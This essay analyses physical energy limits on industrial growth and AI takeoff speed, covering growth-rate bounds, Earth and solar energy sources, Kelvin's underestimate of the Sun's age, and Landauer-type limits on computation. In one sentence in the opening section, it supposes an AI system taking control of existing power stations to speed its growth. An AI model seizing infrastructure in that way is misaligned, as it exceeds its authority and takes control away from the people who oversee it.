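# Energy limits on technological advance and on the speed of AI takeoff

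## What an energy bound on takeoff measures

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or physical power. Its length matters because it is all the time that governments, companies and everyone else would have to react. Most estimates of that length are based on trends in AI research or models of economic growth, whereas an energy bound is based on physics. Every machine that an AI system might run or build needs energy, and building the power plants to supply that energy takes energy too. An analyst can use what is known about energy sources, and what it takes to tap them, to work out limits that no takeoff could exceed.

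Researchers measure takeoff between different start and end points. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. Tom Davidson, in a report on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead defines a takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* discusses Christiano's definition.

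### Capability takeoff and industrial takeoff

Bostrom and Davidson measure capability takeoff, the change in what AI systems can do. Industrial takeoff is the change in physical output, such as energy captured, machines built and robots in use. Christiano's definition is closer to industrial takeoff, and so is the Takeoff Tracker introduced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. The tracker prioritizes direct measures of economic impact over leading indicators.

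AI capability and industrial output could grow at very different speeds. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that people can copy software almost instantly, while factories have to build every robot, so production would lag even if capabilities jumped overnight. Capability can also rise on a fixed power supply. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* cites an estimate that "effective compute", the computation used for AI adjusted for algorithm quality, has grown about tenfold a year. The share of that growth due to better algorithms needs no extra power. An energy bound therefore constrains industrial takeoff directly but capability takeoff only loosely, and readers can easily mistake a bound on one for a bound on the other.

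Binder, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and that this would remove the main limit on production. Today there is little point in building far more factories, because nobody would be free to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Once factories can make robots to staff them, output can go into building more factories and robots, and growth compounds. Binder measures that growth in physical output because the prices used to calculate gross domestic product would lose their meaning as machine-made goods became very cheap. Captured power, in watts, is also a physical measure, with the advantage that every industry needs power.

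### How far and how fast

Energy is the capacity to do work, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy arrives or is used, measured in watts (joules per second). A coal seam is a stock, a fixed number of joules that people can burn quickly or slowly. Sunlight is a flow. It arrives at a rate people can't increase, and using it today doesn't reduce the amount available tomorrow. Stocks and flows therefore need to be accounted for separately. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the first in a series by Binder, estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust oil reserves. The constraint there is the total amount of oil, regardless of how fast wells can pump it.

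An energy bound can limit how far growth could go, expressed as a ceiling in watts, or how fast it could go, expressed as a rate per year. The ceiling in watts depends on accessible power, the rate at which energy from a source could be captured with technology that known physics allows. These ceilings vary so widely that analysts compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, a rise from one gigawatt (a billion watts) to one terawatt (a trillion watts) is three orders of magnitude.

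An economy with a higher long-run ceiling does not necessarily grow faster. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* calculates, from US industrial data for 2017 with robots and computers in place of workers, that an economy using today's mix of energy could grow at up to 1.15 per year, compared with 0.48 per year for an electrified economy running on present-day solar panels. The economy using today's mix grows faster at first but has a lower long-run ceiling because its fossil fuels will run out, unlike sunlight.

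### The shortest possible time

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same proportion in every equal interval. If the growth rate is λ, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by λ. A rate of 1 per year therefore means a doubling every 0.69 years, or a little over eight months. Because growth compounds, this amounts to about 172% growth in a year, not 100%. With allowances for construction delays and harder mining, *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates maximum rates of 0.59 and 0.95 per year, depending on how many hours the factories run. These correspond to doubling times of 1.2 years and nine months.

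Suppose now that an economy captures power P₁ and that someone wants to know how soon it could capture P₂. Let λ_max be the highest growth rate it could reach at any point along the way. In each short interval the logarithm of its power can rise by at most λ_max times the length of the interval. Over the whole period the logarithm has to rise by ln(P₂/P₁). Hence

time from P₁ to P₂ ≥ ln(P₂/P₁) / λ_max

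The formula gives a lower bound on the time as long as the growth rate never exceeds λ_max. Growth need not be exponential, and it may speed up, stall and resume.

In an invented example, an automated economy starts with 1 gigawatt of power and has a ceiling of 1,000 gigawatts. Its power can grow at a continuous rate of at most 2 per year, doubling about every four months. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 6.9 / 2, or about 3.5 years. If the true ceiling is ten times higher, the minimum time rises to 4.6 years, only 14 months more. If the true maximum rate is half as high, the minimum time doubles to 6.9 years. Because the minimum time grows only with the logarithm of the ceiling but is inversely proportional to the rate, an analyst interested in timing should put most of the effort into estimating the rate.

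The starting power, P₁, also has to include whatever power the growing system could seize or buy at the outset, or the bound fails. An AI system that took control of existing power stations could go from 1 gigawatt to 10 without building anything, which in the example would cut the minimum time to 2.3 years.

A finite stock of fuel can also limit growth. While power grows exponentially at a constant rate, the total energy used equals the increase in power divided by the growth rate. Growing to 1,000 gigawatts at a rate of 2 per year therefore uses about 500 gigawatt-years, half of it in the last four months. If the economy burns a fuel of which only 100 gigawatt-years exist, the fuel runs out after about 2.7 years, when power has reached about 200 gigawatts, far below the ceiling set by its power stations.

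### What can make a bound loose or wrong

An upper bound is a value that a quantity cannot exceed under stated assumptions, but it gives no reason to expect the quantity to reach that value. Besides energy, real growth depends on things such as machine tools, chips, permits and owners' willingness to reinvest. A bound that leaves these out is still valid, because they could only slow growth further.

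*The AI industrial explosion part 4* proves this for its own model. The post describes the economy by a matrix with a row and a column for each industry. Each entry records how much of one industry's output it takes to build and maintain the equipment behind a unit of output in another. The maximum growth rate is one divided by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how heavily the industries depend on one another's output and their own. Because no entry is negative, replacing an unknown entry with zero cannot raise the eigenvalue, and so cannot lower the calculated growth rate. Someone who knows only the energy entries can therefore set all the others to zero and still obtain an upper limit on the real economy's growth rate.

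Because of this omission, the bound may be far too high. In the same post's data for present-day technology, oil and gas extraction alone gives a bound of 9.0 per year, which is valid but a poor guide to the growth rate, since it is nearly eight times the 1.15 per year for all industries together.

Leaving out an energy source is much worse, because an additional source could make growth go further or faster. For example, in 1862 William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) calculated that the Sun had most probably shone on the Earth for less than 100 million years, since no heat source known at the time could have kept it burning longer. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. His estimate was too low because nobody yet knew of nuclear fusion, and more careful arithmetic could not have corrected it.

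Assumptions about technology can fail in the same way. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy production could double on a scale of weeks without atomically precise manufacturing, the still speculative construction of objects atom by atom. The post cannot rule out doubling in several days if nanotechnology could do all its work locally, without moving power over long distances. Each figure can be correct under its own assumptions, so anyone who quotes either should say which technologies it allows.

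### Forecasts and feasibility arguments

An energy bound's only contribution to a forecast is to put the probability of outcomes beyond the bound near zero, provided that its assumptions hold. The likelihood of outcomes below the bound depends on choices as much as physics. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months instead of roughly every year, but no energy calculation could show what share its owners would reinvest. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposting Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and it holds for bounds in general.

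Forecasts also tend to extrapolate from past trends, so they depend on the period chosen. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that anyone who extrapolated from the technological progress of the 1700s without foreseeing the industrial revolution would have badly underestimated progress in the 1800s. A physical bound does not depend on the choice of period, but it usually gives a much less precise estimate of what to expect.

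A feasibility argument describes a particular way of doing something and shows that known physics permits it, so the best achievable performance must be at least that good, whereas a bound shows that performance can be no better than some limit. The engineer Eric Drexler calls the method exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he gives the example of spaceflight. Early in the 20th century nobody could build a large rocket, but engineers understood propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures, and those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg apply the method to the settlement of other galaxies in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They write that showing a machine is compatible with known physics is the easy part,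 and that estimating when, how and whether anyone could build it is far subtler.

"Conservative" has opposite meanings in feasibility arguments and upper bounds. In a feasibility argument, a conservative assumption is pessimistic about technology, because a plan that works with mediocre machines also works with better ones. In an upper bound, it has to be optimistic, because a bound that assumes mediocre machines fails as soon as someone builds good ones. The growth rates in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* can be read as either an upper or a lower bound. They are the maximum for an economy confined to existing production methods. For readers who expect AI to improve those methods, the post describes the result as a "conservative lower bound" on how fast an economy with improved methods could grow if it reinvested everything.

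Together, the two kinds of argument can give a range for the shortest physically achievable doubling time. Existing methods would allow a doubling in about a year. The energy bound in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, which accounts for construction delays but excludes atomically precise manufacturing, is one doubling every 9 to 23 days, depending on the design of the power grid. Without atomically precise manufacturing, the shortest achievable time lies somewhere between these two estimates, which differ by more than a factor of ten.

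### The order of work

The steps of an estimate like this have to be done in order, because each uses the result of an earlier one. A reviewer can follow the same steps and check at each whether any doubtful assumption errs toward more energy or faster growth, as an upper bound requires.

1. Define what is growing, how much power it commands at the start, and what level counts as the end. State which technologies the estimate allows.
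2. List the energy sources, with the accessible power of each and, for fuels, the total stock. A gap in this list can invalidate everything after it.
3. Convert the available power into whatever the question is about, for instance a maximum amount of computation.
4. Subtract conversion losses, allow for the need to get rid of waste heat, and ask how much of the remainder anyone could direct to a single purpose.
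5. Work out the highest growth rate that the energy system permits. This depends on its energy payback time, the time it needs to produce the energy that was used to build it, and on the delays in construction.
6. Compare that rate with the limits set by other industries, and use the lowest.
7. If the end point needs more power than the Earth can supply, repeat the calculation for space, where the ceiling and the growth rate are both different.
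8. Put the starting power, the end point and the growth rate into the time formula. The result is a minimum time, and turning it into a forecast takes separate evidence about what people and AI systems would choose to do.

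## Listing the known energy sources and finding the largest accessible one

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) in 2025, or an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Fossil fuels provided 86% of it. This total is mostly the heat content of fuel, and about two-thirds of the supply is lost as waste heat, as the think tank Ember notes in its foreword to the review. On a slightly older base of 18 TW, 100 times present use is 1.8 petawatts (PW), or 1,800 TW, and 1,000 times is 18 PW.

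Listing energy sources by where the energy originates is less likely to miss one than listing fuels. Nearly all the energy within reach on Earth comes from sunlight, the heat of the interior, the motions of the Earth and Moon, or the nuclei of atoms. Wind, rivers, crops and fossil fuels all carry or store energy from sunlight, so adding wind power to the sunlight that drives it counts the same energy twice. If, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, the list should also include processes that so far happen only in nature, such as the fusion of ordinary hydrogen in stars.

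### The sources on Earth

The coal, oil and gas that companies could extract profitably today, known as reserves, contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon. Poorer and less certain deposits bring the total to at least 7.5 trillion tonnes. At roughly 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, the reserves hold 4 × 10²² joules and the total is about 3 × 10²³. The reserves would meet present demand for about 70 years, or 100 times that demand for eight months. Burning all the deposits would release about eight times as much carbon as the atmosphere now holds.

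About 1% of the sunlight that reaches the planet becomes wind. This amounts to between 1,000 and 2,000 TW, most of it high above the ground, and turbines slow the wind they draw on. An economy a hundred times the size of today's would need nearly all of this power if it ran on wind. Rivers release about 5 TW as they flow to the sea, and tides release about 4 TW.

Heat flows out of the Earth's interior at about 47 TW. Murphy (2021), in *Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet*, judges that wave, tidal and geothermal power are probably too small to deserve serious attention, which is true of them as flows. The rock beneath the continents also stores roughly 10²⁶ joules of heat in the top five kilometers, and drillers could extract it far faster than the interior replaces it. Most of that rock is too cool to run an engine efficiently, so it is a poor choice for a power company, but it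 must be included in an upper bound on accessible energy.

Identified uranium deposits contain about 8 million tonnes. Present reactors mainly burn uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The uranium-235 in these deposits would run a hundredfold economy for about a month. Breeder reactors, which turn the much more common uranium-238 into fuel, could extend this to 12 years. Seawater holds more than 500 times as much uranium as the deposits, but at only three milligrams per tonne. Even ordinary granite contains a few grams per tonne, so it holds more energy per kilogram than coal if breeders can use all the uranium. How long fission fuel would last therefore depends on how low a concentration of uranium people are willing to mine.

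Fusion fuel is far more plentiful. About one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium with tritium, a still heavier form that hardly occurs in nature. Reactors would have to breed tritium from lithium, which would run out long before deuterium. Fusing deuterium with itself is harder but needs no lithium, and the deuterium in the oceans could release nearly 2 × 10³¹ joules this way.

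| Source | Stock or flow | What limits access | At 100 times present use | At 1,000 times present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | Stock: 4 × 10²² J in reserves, at least 3 × 10²³ J in all | Poor deposits, carbon dioxide | 8 months (reserves), 5 years (all) | 4 weeks (reserves), 6 months (all) |
| Wind | Flow: 1,000–2,000 TW | Height, turbines slowing the wind | Would need practically all wind | Too small |
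| Rivers and tides | Flow: about 9 TW together | Few suitable sites | Too small | Too small |
| Geothermal | Flow: 47 TW. Stock: about 10²⁶ J | Low temperatures, drilling | 1,800 years (stock) | 180 years (stock) |
| Fission with breeders | Stock: 7 × 10²³ J in deposits, 4 × 10²⁶ J in seawater | Extracting dilute uranium | 12 years (deposits), 7,000 years (seawater) | 1 year (deposits), 700 years (seawater) |
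| Deuterium fusion | Stock: nearly 2 × 10³¹ J | No working power station yet | 300 million years | 30 million years |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | Flow: 174 PW | Area, night, clouds, conversion losses | Billions of years, with panels on 30% of land | Billions of years, with panels on almost 90% of the planet, sea included |
| The Sun's whole output | Flow: 3.85 × 10²⁶ W | Collectors in space | Billions of years | Billions of years |

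The durations assume constant use and count energy as heat, while the panel areas for sunlight are for electricity. The stock estimates are rough, and several could be off by a factor of two or more.

Sunlight is the largest energy source on Earth that people already know how to tap on a large scale. Known physics allows a larger one, since deuterium fusion could in principle release energy faster than sunlight delivers it. At 174 PW, the rate at which sunlight reaches Earth, the deuterium in the oceans would last about 3 million years. If deuterium fusion works, power use on Earth will be limited by the disposal of waste heat instead of by energy supply.

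### Energy per kilogram

Burning a kilogram of coal, not counting the mass of the oxygen, releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules. For nuclear reactions, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the fraction of the fuel's mass that turns into energy. Multiplying that fraction by the square of the speed of light, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, gives the energy released per kilogram of fuel.

A uranium-235 nucleus has a mass-energy of 219 billion electronvolts and releases about 200 million of them when it splits. Fission therefore converts 0.092% of the mass to energy and yields 8.3 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, nearly 3 million times as much as coal. Fusing deuterium with tritium converts 0.375% and yields 3.4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. Fusing ordinary hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, converts about 0.7% and yields 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. *Before Bethe* (Kragh, 2022) traces the 0.7% figure to measurements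 made around 1920. Complete conversion would yield 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, about 140 times as much as hydrogen fusion.

Real machines get less than the theoretical yield. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 90% of it for their fission rockets, and acknowledge that this may be their least conservative assumption. They write that current reactor designs could exceed 50%. An upper-bound calculation should use 100%.

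### Antimatter and black holes

Antimatter is a store of energy, like a battery, rather than a source, because there are no deposits of it to mine. It converts completely to energy when it meets ordinary matter, but a machine that makes antimatter also creates an equal amount of matter. Making each kilogram therefore takes at least 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules, the same amount released when it annihilates with a kilogram of matter. Armstrong and Sandberg's probe uses antimatter as stored fuel for slowing down at its destination, with an efficiency of about 18.5%.

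Gas spiralling into a black hole can radiate between about 6% and 42% of its mass as energy, depending on how fast the hole spins. The upper figure is 60 times the yield of hydrogen fusion. But the nearest known black hole is more than 1,500 light-years away, so no machine sent from Earth could reach it in less than 1,500 years.

A very small black hole would be a much more practical energy source. In theory, black holes turn their own mass into radiation, and smaller ones do so faster. One with the mass of a mountain, about 6 × 10¹¹ kilograms, would emit around a gigawatt. But it would be about the size of a proton, and nobody knows how to squeeze so much matter into so little space. Black holes are therefore a known energy source but not an accessible one, at least for a takeoff that lasts years or decades. If someone learned to make small ones, any matter could be used as fuel.

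### Why estimates of Earth-based solar power differ

Sunlight delivers 1.36 kilowatts per square meter at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth intercepts it over a disc of its own radius, for a total of 174 PW. At a sunny site, about 200 watts per square meter reach the ground, averaged over day and night. Thin panels that convert 25% of that, then lose a fifth of their output to dust, heat and wiring, deliver 40 watts per square meter. At that rate, panels covering the Earth's 149 million square kilometers of land would generate about 6 PW of electricity, some 330 times present energy use.

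Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) instead gives a factor of about 3,000, which on the same base is 54 PW. Panels on land could not generate that much electricity, because only about 30 PW of sunlight reaches the land. The factor may count the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere above land, which is about 51 PW. If so, the gap between 3,000 and 330 is almost entirely due to losses, because the atmosphere removes about 40% of the light and the panels fail to convert most of the rest. Other calculations could also give 3,000, such as one that includes the sea and assumes panels more than 50% efficient.

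Shulman (2020), in *Terrestrial solar energy could eventually support extremely large economies and populations*, estimates the potential at about a thousand times present use, which lies between these two factors. The factor also depends on how present use is measured. Comparing 6 PW of electricity with 18 TW of mostly heat understates the increase, because only about a third of the 18 TW does useful work. Dividing 6 PW by that third gives a factor of about 1,000.

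The 6 PW figure is too high to be a realistic plan because it treats all land as sunny and leaves no room for forests, farms or cities. It is still too low for an upper bound, since people could also put panels on the sea, and an ideal panel with two light-absorbing layers could convert about 46% of sunlight. A bound on solar power that holds however good panels become would have to use the full 174 PW, nearly 10,000 times present use. Going from 6 to 174 PW takes fewer than five doublings, so using the higher figure would not change a takeoff time very much.

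### The Sun's whole output

The Sun radiates 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times present energy use, and the Earth intercepts less than one part in 2 billion of it. Collecting much of the rest would take a Dyson swarm, a large set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Forethought describes the step from Earth-based solar power to the Sun's whole output as a factor of a billion, but the factor is about 7 billion if Earth-based solar supplies 54 PW and about 60 billion if it supplies 6 PW.

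The Sun's output is by far the largest flow of energy in the solar system, and it limits any solar-powered economy there. Stocks of energy can in principle provide more power than this flow for a time, as they can on Earth. Jupiter contains enough deuterium to match the Sun's output for more than a thousand years. A strict limit on all power in the solar system would therefore need a further argument, for instance about how many reactors anyone could build and cool.

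### How Kelvin bounded the age of the Sun

The list is reliable only if nobody has overlooked a larger source, as Thomson (Lord Kelvin) did when he estimated the Sun's age. The French physicist Claude Pouillet had measured the strength of sunlight in 1838, and once physicists had established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, it was clear that the Sun had to be drawing on a limited supply of energy. Dividing that supply by the Sun's power output would give the Sun's lifetime.

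In 1854, Thomson wrote that only three explanations of the Sun's heat were conceivable: the Sun was a hot body gradually cooling, it was burning like a fire, or meteors were falling into it (Kragh 2016, *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910*). He rejected the first two. Chemical burning could have kept the Sun going for only about 10,000 years, according to *Solar Neutrino Physics*. Meteors could supply more heat, since the German physician Robert Mayer had calculated that a falling asteroid would release thousands of times as much as an equal mass of coal. But Thomson's explanation required a hundred Earth masses of meteors every 4,750 years, and his own calculations later showed that there wasn't enough matter near the Sun.

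By 1862 he thought the meteors had fallen in the distant past, and he had adopted the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that the Sun heats itself by shrinking under its own gravity. A sphere of uniform density with mass M and radius R releases (3/5)GM²/R of energy as it contracts from a very large cloud, where G is the gravitational constant. With modern values for the Sun, this is 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules, or about 19 million years of sunlight at the present rate. A Sun that is denser at the center would have released more.

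For that reason Thomson, in *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, allowed for the sun having started with 50 or even 100 million years' worth of heat, above a low estimate of 10 million. He therefore thought it most probable that the sun had lit the earth for less than 100 million years, and almost certain that it had done so for less than 500 million. He wrote that people could not count on sunlight for many million years more, "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation".

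Thomson deserves some of the credit he often gets for this reservation, but he applied it only to the Sun's future. An unknown energy source would have undermined his figure for its past just as much. His later refinements made that figure less accurate. In 1887, he used a new measurement of sunlight that was more than 50% too high and cut his estimate of the Sun's past age to 20 million years.

There were warnings that physicists had missed a source of energy for the Sun. Geologists thought the Earth was at least 100 million years old, and astronomers looked for signs that the Sun was shrinking and found none. In 1878 the self-taught Scottish geologist James Croll objected that there might well be another source even if physicists couldn't conceive of one. His candidate, a collision between two fast-moving bodies, was no better supported than the theory he attacked. In 1899 the American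 geologist Thomas Chamberlin came much closer to the answer when he pointed out that nobody knew what atoms were like inside, and that they might hold enormous energies that conditions at the center of the Sun could release.

Four years later Pierre Curie and his assistant Albert Laborde measured the heat that radium gives off. Kragh puts it at about 200,000 times the energy of burning coal. Ernest Rutherford calculated in 1904 that 2.5 parts of radium per million would account for all the Sun's heat, and that energy inside atoms might let the Sun shine 50 to 500 times longer than Thomson had thought. Radium was the wrong explanation, since its spectral lines did not appear in sunlight, and astronomers gave up on it around 1910. By then they also doubted that contraction powered the Sun, but they had no other explanation.

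In 1920 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed that stars get their energy by turning hydrogen into helium. He wrote that this would supply more than enough energy if just 5% of a star's mass began as hydrogen. But he was unsure, and by the late 1920s he leaned towards the annihilation of protons with electrons instead. In 1929 Robert Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans used the new quantum mechanics to show how nuclei could fuse inside stars, and Hans Bethe worked out the reactions in the late 1930s. The Sun's age is now known to be more than 200 times Thomson's last estimate.

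Thomson could have avoided the mistake by giving more weight to the geologists, whose evidence did not depend on his list of sources. He did not need the correct theory, which, as MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* notes, he could not possibly have found before the discovery of the atom's structure.

### Could today's list have a similar gap?

Physicists can reply that their list is far better tested. Thomson had no theory of what matter was made of, so he could not know how much energy it could hold. Einstein's relation between mass and energy now gives the total for any piece of matter, whatever process releases it. Thomson estimated that gravitational contraction would release about 10¹¹ joules per kilogram of Sun, nearly a million times less than complete conversion of mass to energy would. Hydrogen fusion, which is already on today's list, releases only 140 times less than complete conversion.

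The age of the oldest meteorites agrees with the theory of how the Sun burns, and detectors on Earth pick up the neutrinos that the Sun's fusion reactions should produce. Around 1930 the physicist Niels Bohr suggested that energy might not be conserved inside stars, but he was wrong.

Physics still has large gaps, most obviously dark matter and dark energy, which together make up about 95% of the energy in the universe. But astronomers have measured roughly how much of each there is, and there is very little near Earth. Converting all the dark matter passing through the Earth entirely into energy would yield about 1% of the power of the sunlight that the planet intercepts. The dark energy in a volume the size of the Earth is roughly equal to the heat from burning 20 tonnes of coal. Any undiscovered source bigger than the Sun would have to be something whose gravity astronomers have not noticed.

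This is a good argument about how much energy exists, but a much weaker one about how easily anyone could access it. A simple device for fusing ordinary hydrogen, or for converting rock entirely into energy, would not violate conservation of energy, and it might be much lighter and quicker to build than a solar panel. On Earth, such a device would hardly raise the limit on usable power, because deuterium alone could already supply more power than the planet could shed as heat. But it could let the energy system grow faster and so shorten the minimum takeoff time.

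Past successes of calculation from known physics support an upper bound less than they appear to. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* gives the example of Arthur C. Clarke, who worked out how three satellites could relay signals around almost the whole world about 19 years before it happened. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked its examples to make its point. The examples are also arguments that something is feasible, which new discoveries rarely upset. No new physics was going to stop Clarke's satellites from working. An upper bound, however, is vulnerable to any new discovery, as Thomson's was to radium.

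Someone would also have to find and exploit the new source before the takeoff ended. Half a century passed between Curie's measurement and the first nuclear power station, in 1954. AI systems might get from discovery to use much faster, though nobody can say by how much. A sensible forecast would state the bound for known sources and give a separate probability that a better source will be found in time. That probability seems very small for a source larger than the Sun, but it should be a good deal higher for a quicker way to release energy that physicists already know about.

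## Converting available power into a ceiling on computation

The limit on computation, in operations per second, is the accessible power in watts multiplied by the number of operations a computer can perform per joule. For example, a one-gigawatt data center whose chips perform 10¹³ operations per joule can run at most 10²² operations per second. Engineers keep raising the number of operations per joule, so a lasting ceiling also requires a physical limit on that number.

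### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. Imagine a memory that stores one bit as a single gas molecule in a box, in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means making it 0 whatever it was before. Someone could do this by removing the partition between the halves and slowly pushing the molecule into the left half with a piston. The molecule pushes back with an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and V is the volume. Halving the volume therefore takes

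work = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

and all of this work ends up as heat in the surroundings. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is the same for any mechanism. Erasure takes the memory from two equally likely states to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. In 2012 physicists in Lyon and their colleagues tested this with a tiny glass bead in a laser trap that had two resting places, one for 0 and one for 1. The average heat approached kT ln 2 as they erased the bit more slowly.

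The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase bits using less energy. On Earth, cooling the computer saves no energy overall, because a refrigerator has to do work to move the heat to the warmer surroundings. An ideal refrigerator that removes heat Q at temperature T₁ and releases heat at T₂ uses Q(T₂/T₁ − 1) of work. Adding that to the kT₁ ln 2 for the erasure gives exactly kT₂ ln 2, the energy needed without any cooling. A computer in deep space could erase more bits per joule because its surroundings are much colder.

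### From erased bits to operations

AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers, so the next step is to estimate how many bits each operation erases. Forethought assumes 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two of them and produces one, which loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more. Rounding to 10 erasures per operation gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought estimated that chips in March 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, some 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit.

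That figure for existing chips was a little generous. Nvidia rates its B200 chip at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second on about 1,000 watts, or 4.5 × 10¹² per joule. The ratings of its newer Rubin chip work out to roughly 9 × 10¹² per joule. The B200 is therefore 6.9 orders of magnitude below the limit, and Rubin is 6.6 below it. These are peak ratings for the chip alone. Training runs often achieve less than half of the peak, and data centers also have to power memory, networks and cooling, so the real efficiency may be about a quarter of the rated one, and the gap more than 7 orders of magnitude. Familiar technology may be unable to close much of this gap. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI that current types of chip could improve only about 200-fold, or a little over 2 orders of magnitude.

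The number of erasures per operation is less certain than the efficiency of chips. An 8-bit multiplier consists of a few hundred logic gates, each of which overwrites its previous output in an ordinary circuit. Counting one erased bit per gate would lower the limit to about 10¹⁸ operations per joule, only 5 orders of magnitude above today's chips. But an upper bound should use the smallest number of erasures that physics allows, which can be far below 10. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes 2 trillion operations. The matrices contain 1.6 billion bits in total, so a machine that erased only its inputs would erase less than one bit per thousand operations. Forethought's 10 is a reasonable guess at how well ordinary logic could ever do, but it isn't a physical limit.

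The table applies the efficiency of current chips and Forethought's limit to several of the power supplies discussed so far.

| Power supply | Watts | Operations per second at 10¹³ per joule | Operations per second at 3 × 10¹⁹ per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power station | 10⁹ | 10²² | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| World electricity today | 3.6 × 10¹² | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10³² |
| Solar panels on all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁵ |
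| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³⁶ |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.85 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10³⁹ | 10⁴⁶ |

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two bits through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again returns it to 0.

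Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 how to run any program this way. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the program backward until its working memory is blank again. This takes about twice as many steps and much more memory. Later methods need less memory but take more steps.

A reversible computer would still lose some energy to effects such as electrical resistance. In many designs, an operation that takes twice as long loses half as much. Suppose that N devices each take a time τ per operation and lose c/τ joules each time, where c is a constant. Together they use a power P of Nc/τ², and the number of operations they perform per second is

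N/τ = √(NP/c)

On a fixed power supply, four times as many reversible devices, each running at half the speed, would therefore do twice as much computing. So a limit on power does not limit reversible computing unless something also limits the number of devices, such as the materials or energy needed to build them. The energy lost per operation can't fall to zero, because any real machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

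A ceiling based on 10 erasures per operation holds only if computers stay irreversible. No reversible computer yet competes with ordinary chips, and a takeoff might be over before one does.

### The Bremermann and Lloyd limits

Some limits apply to reversible computers too. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, proposed that no computer of mass m can process more than mc²/h bits per second, where c is now the speed of light and h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). He took all the energy in the computer's mass and assumed that quantum mechanics allows about one distinguishable signal per second for every 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joules. The limit is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram.

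In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd derived a more rigorous limit from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. Under the theorem, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs a time of at least h/(4E) to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. A computer can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes per second. If its entire mass counts as energy, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram.

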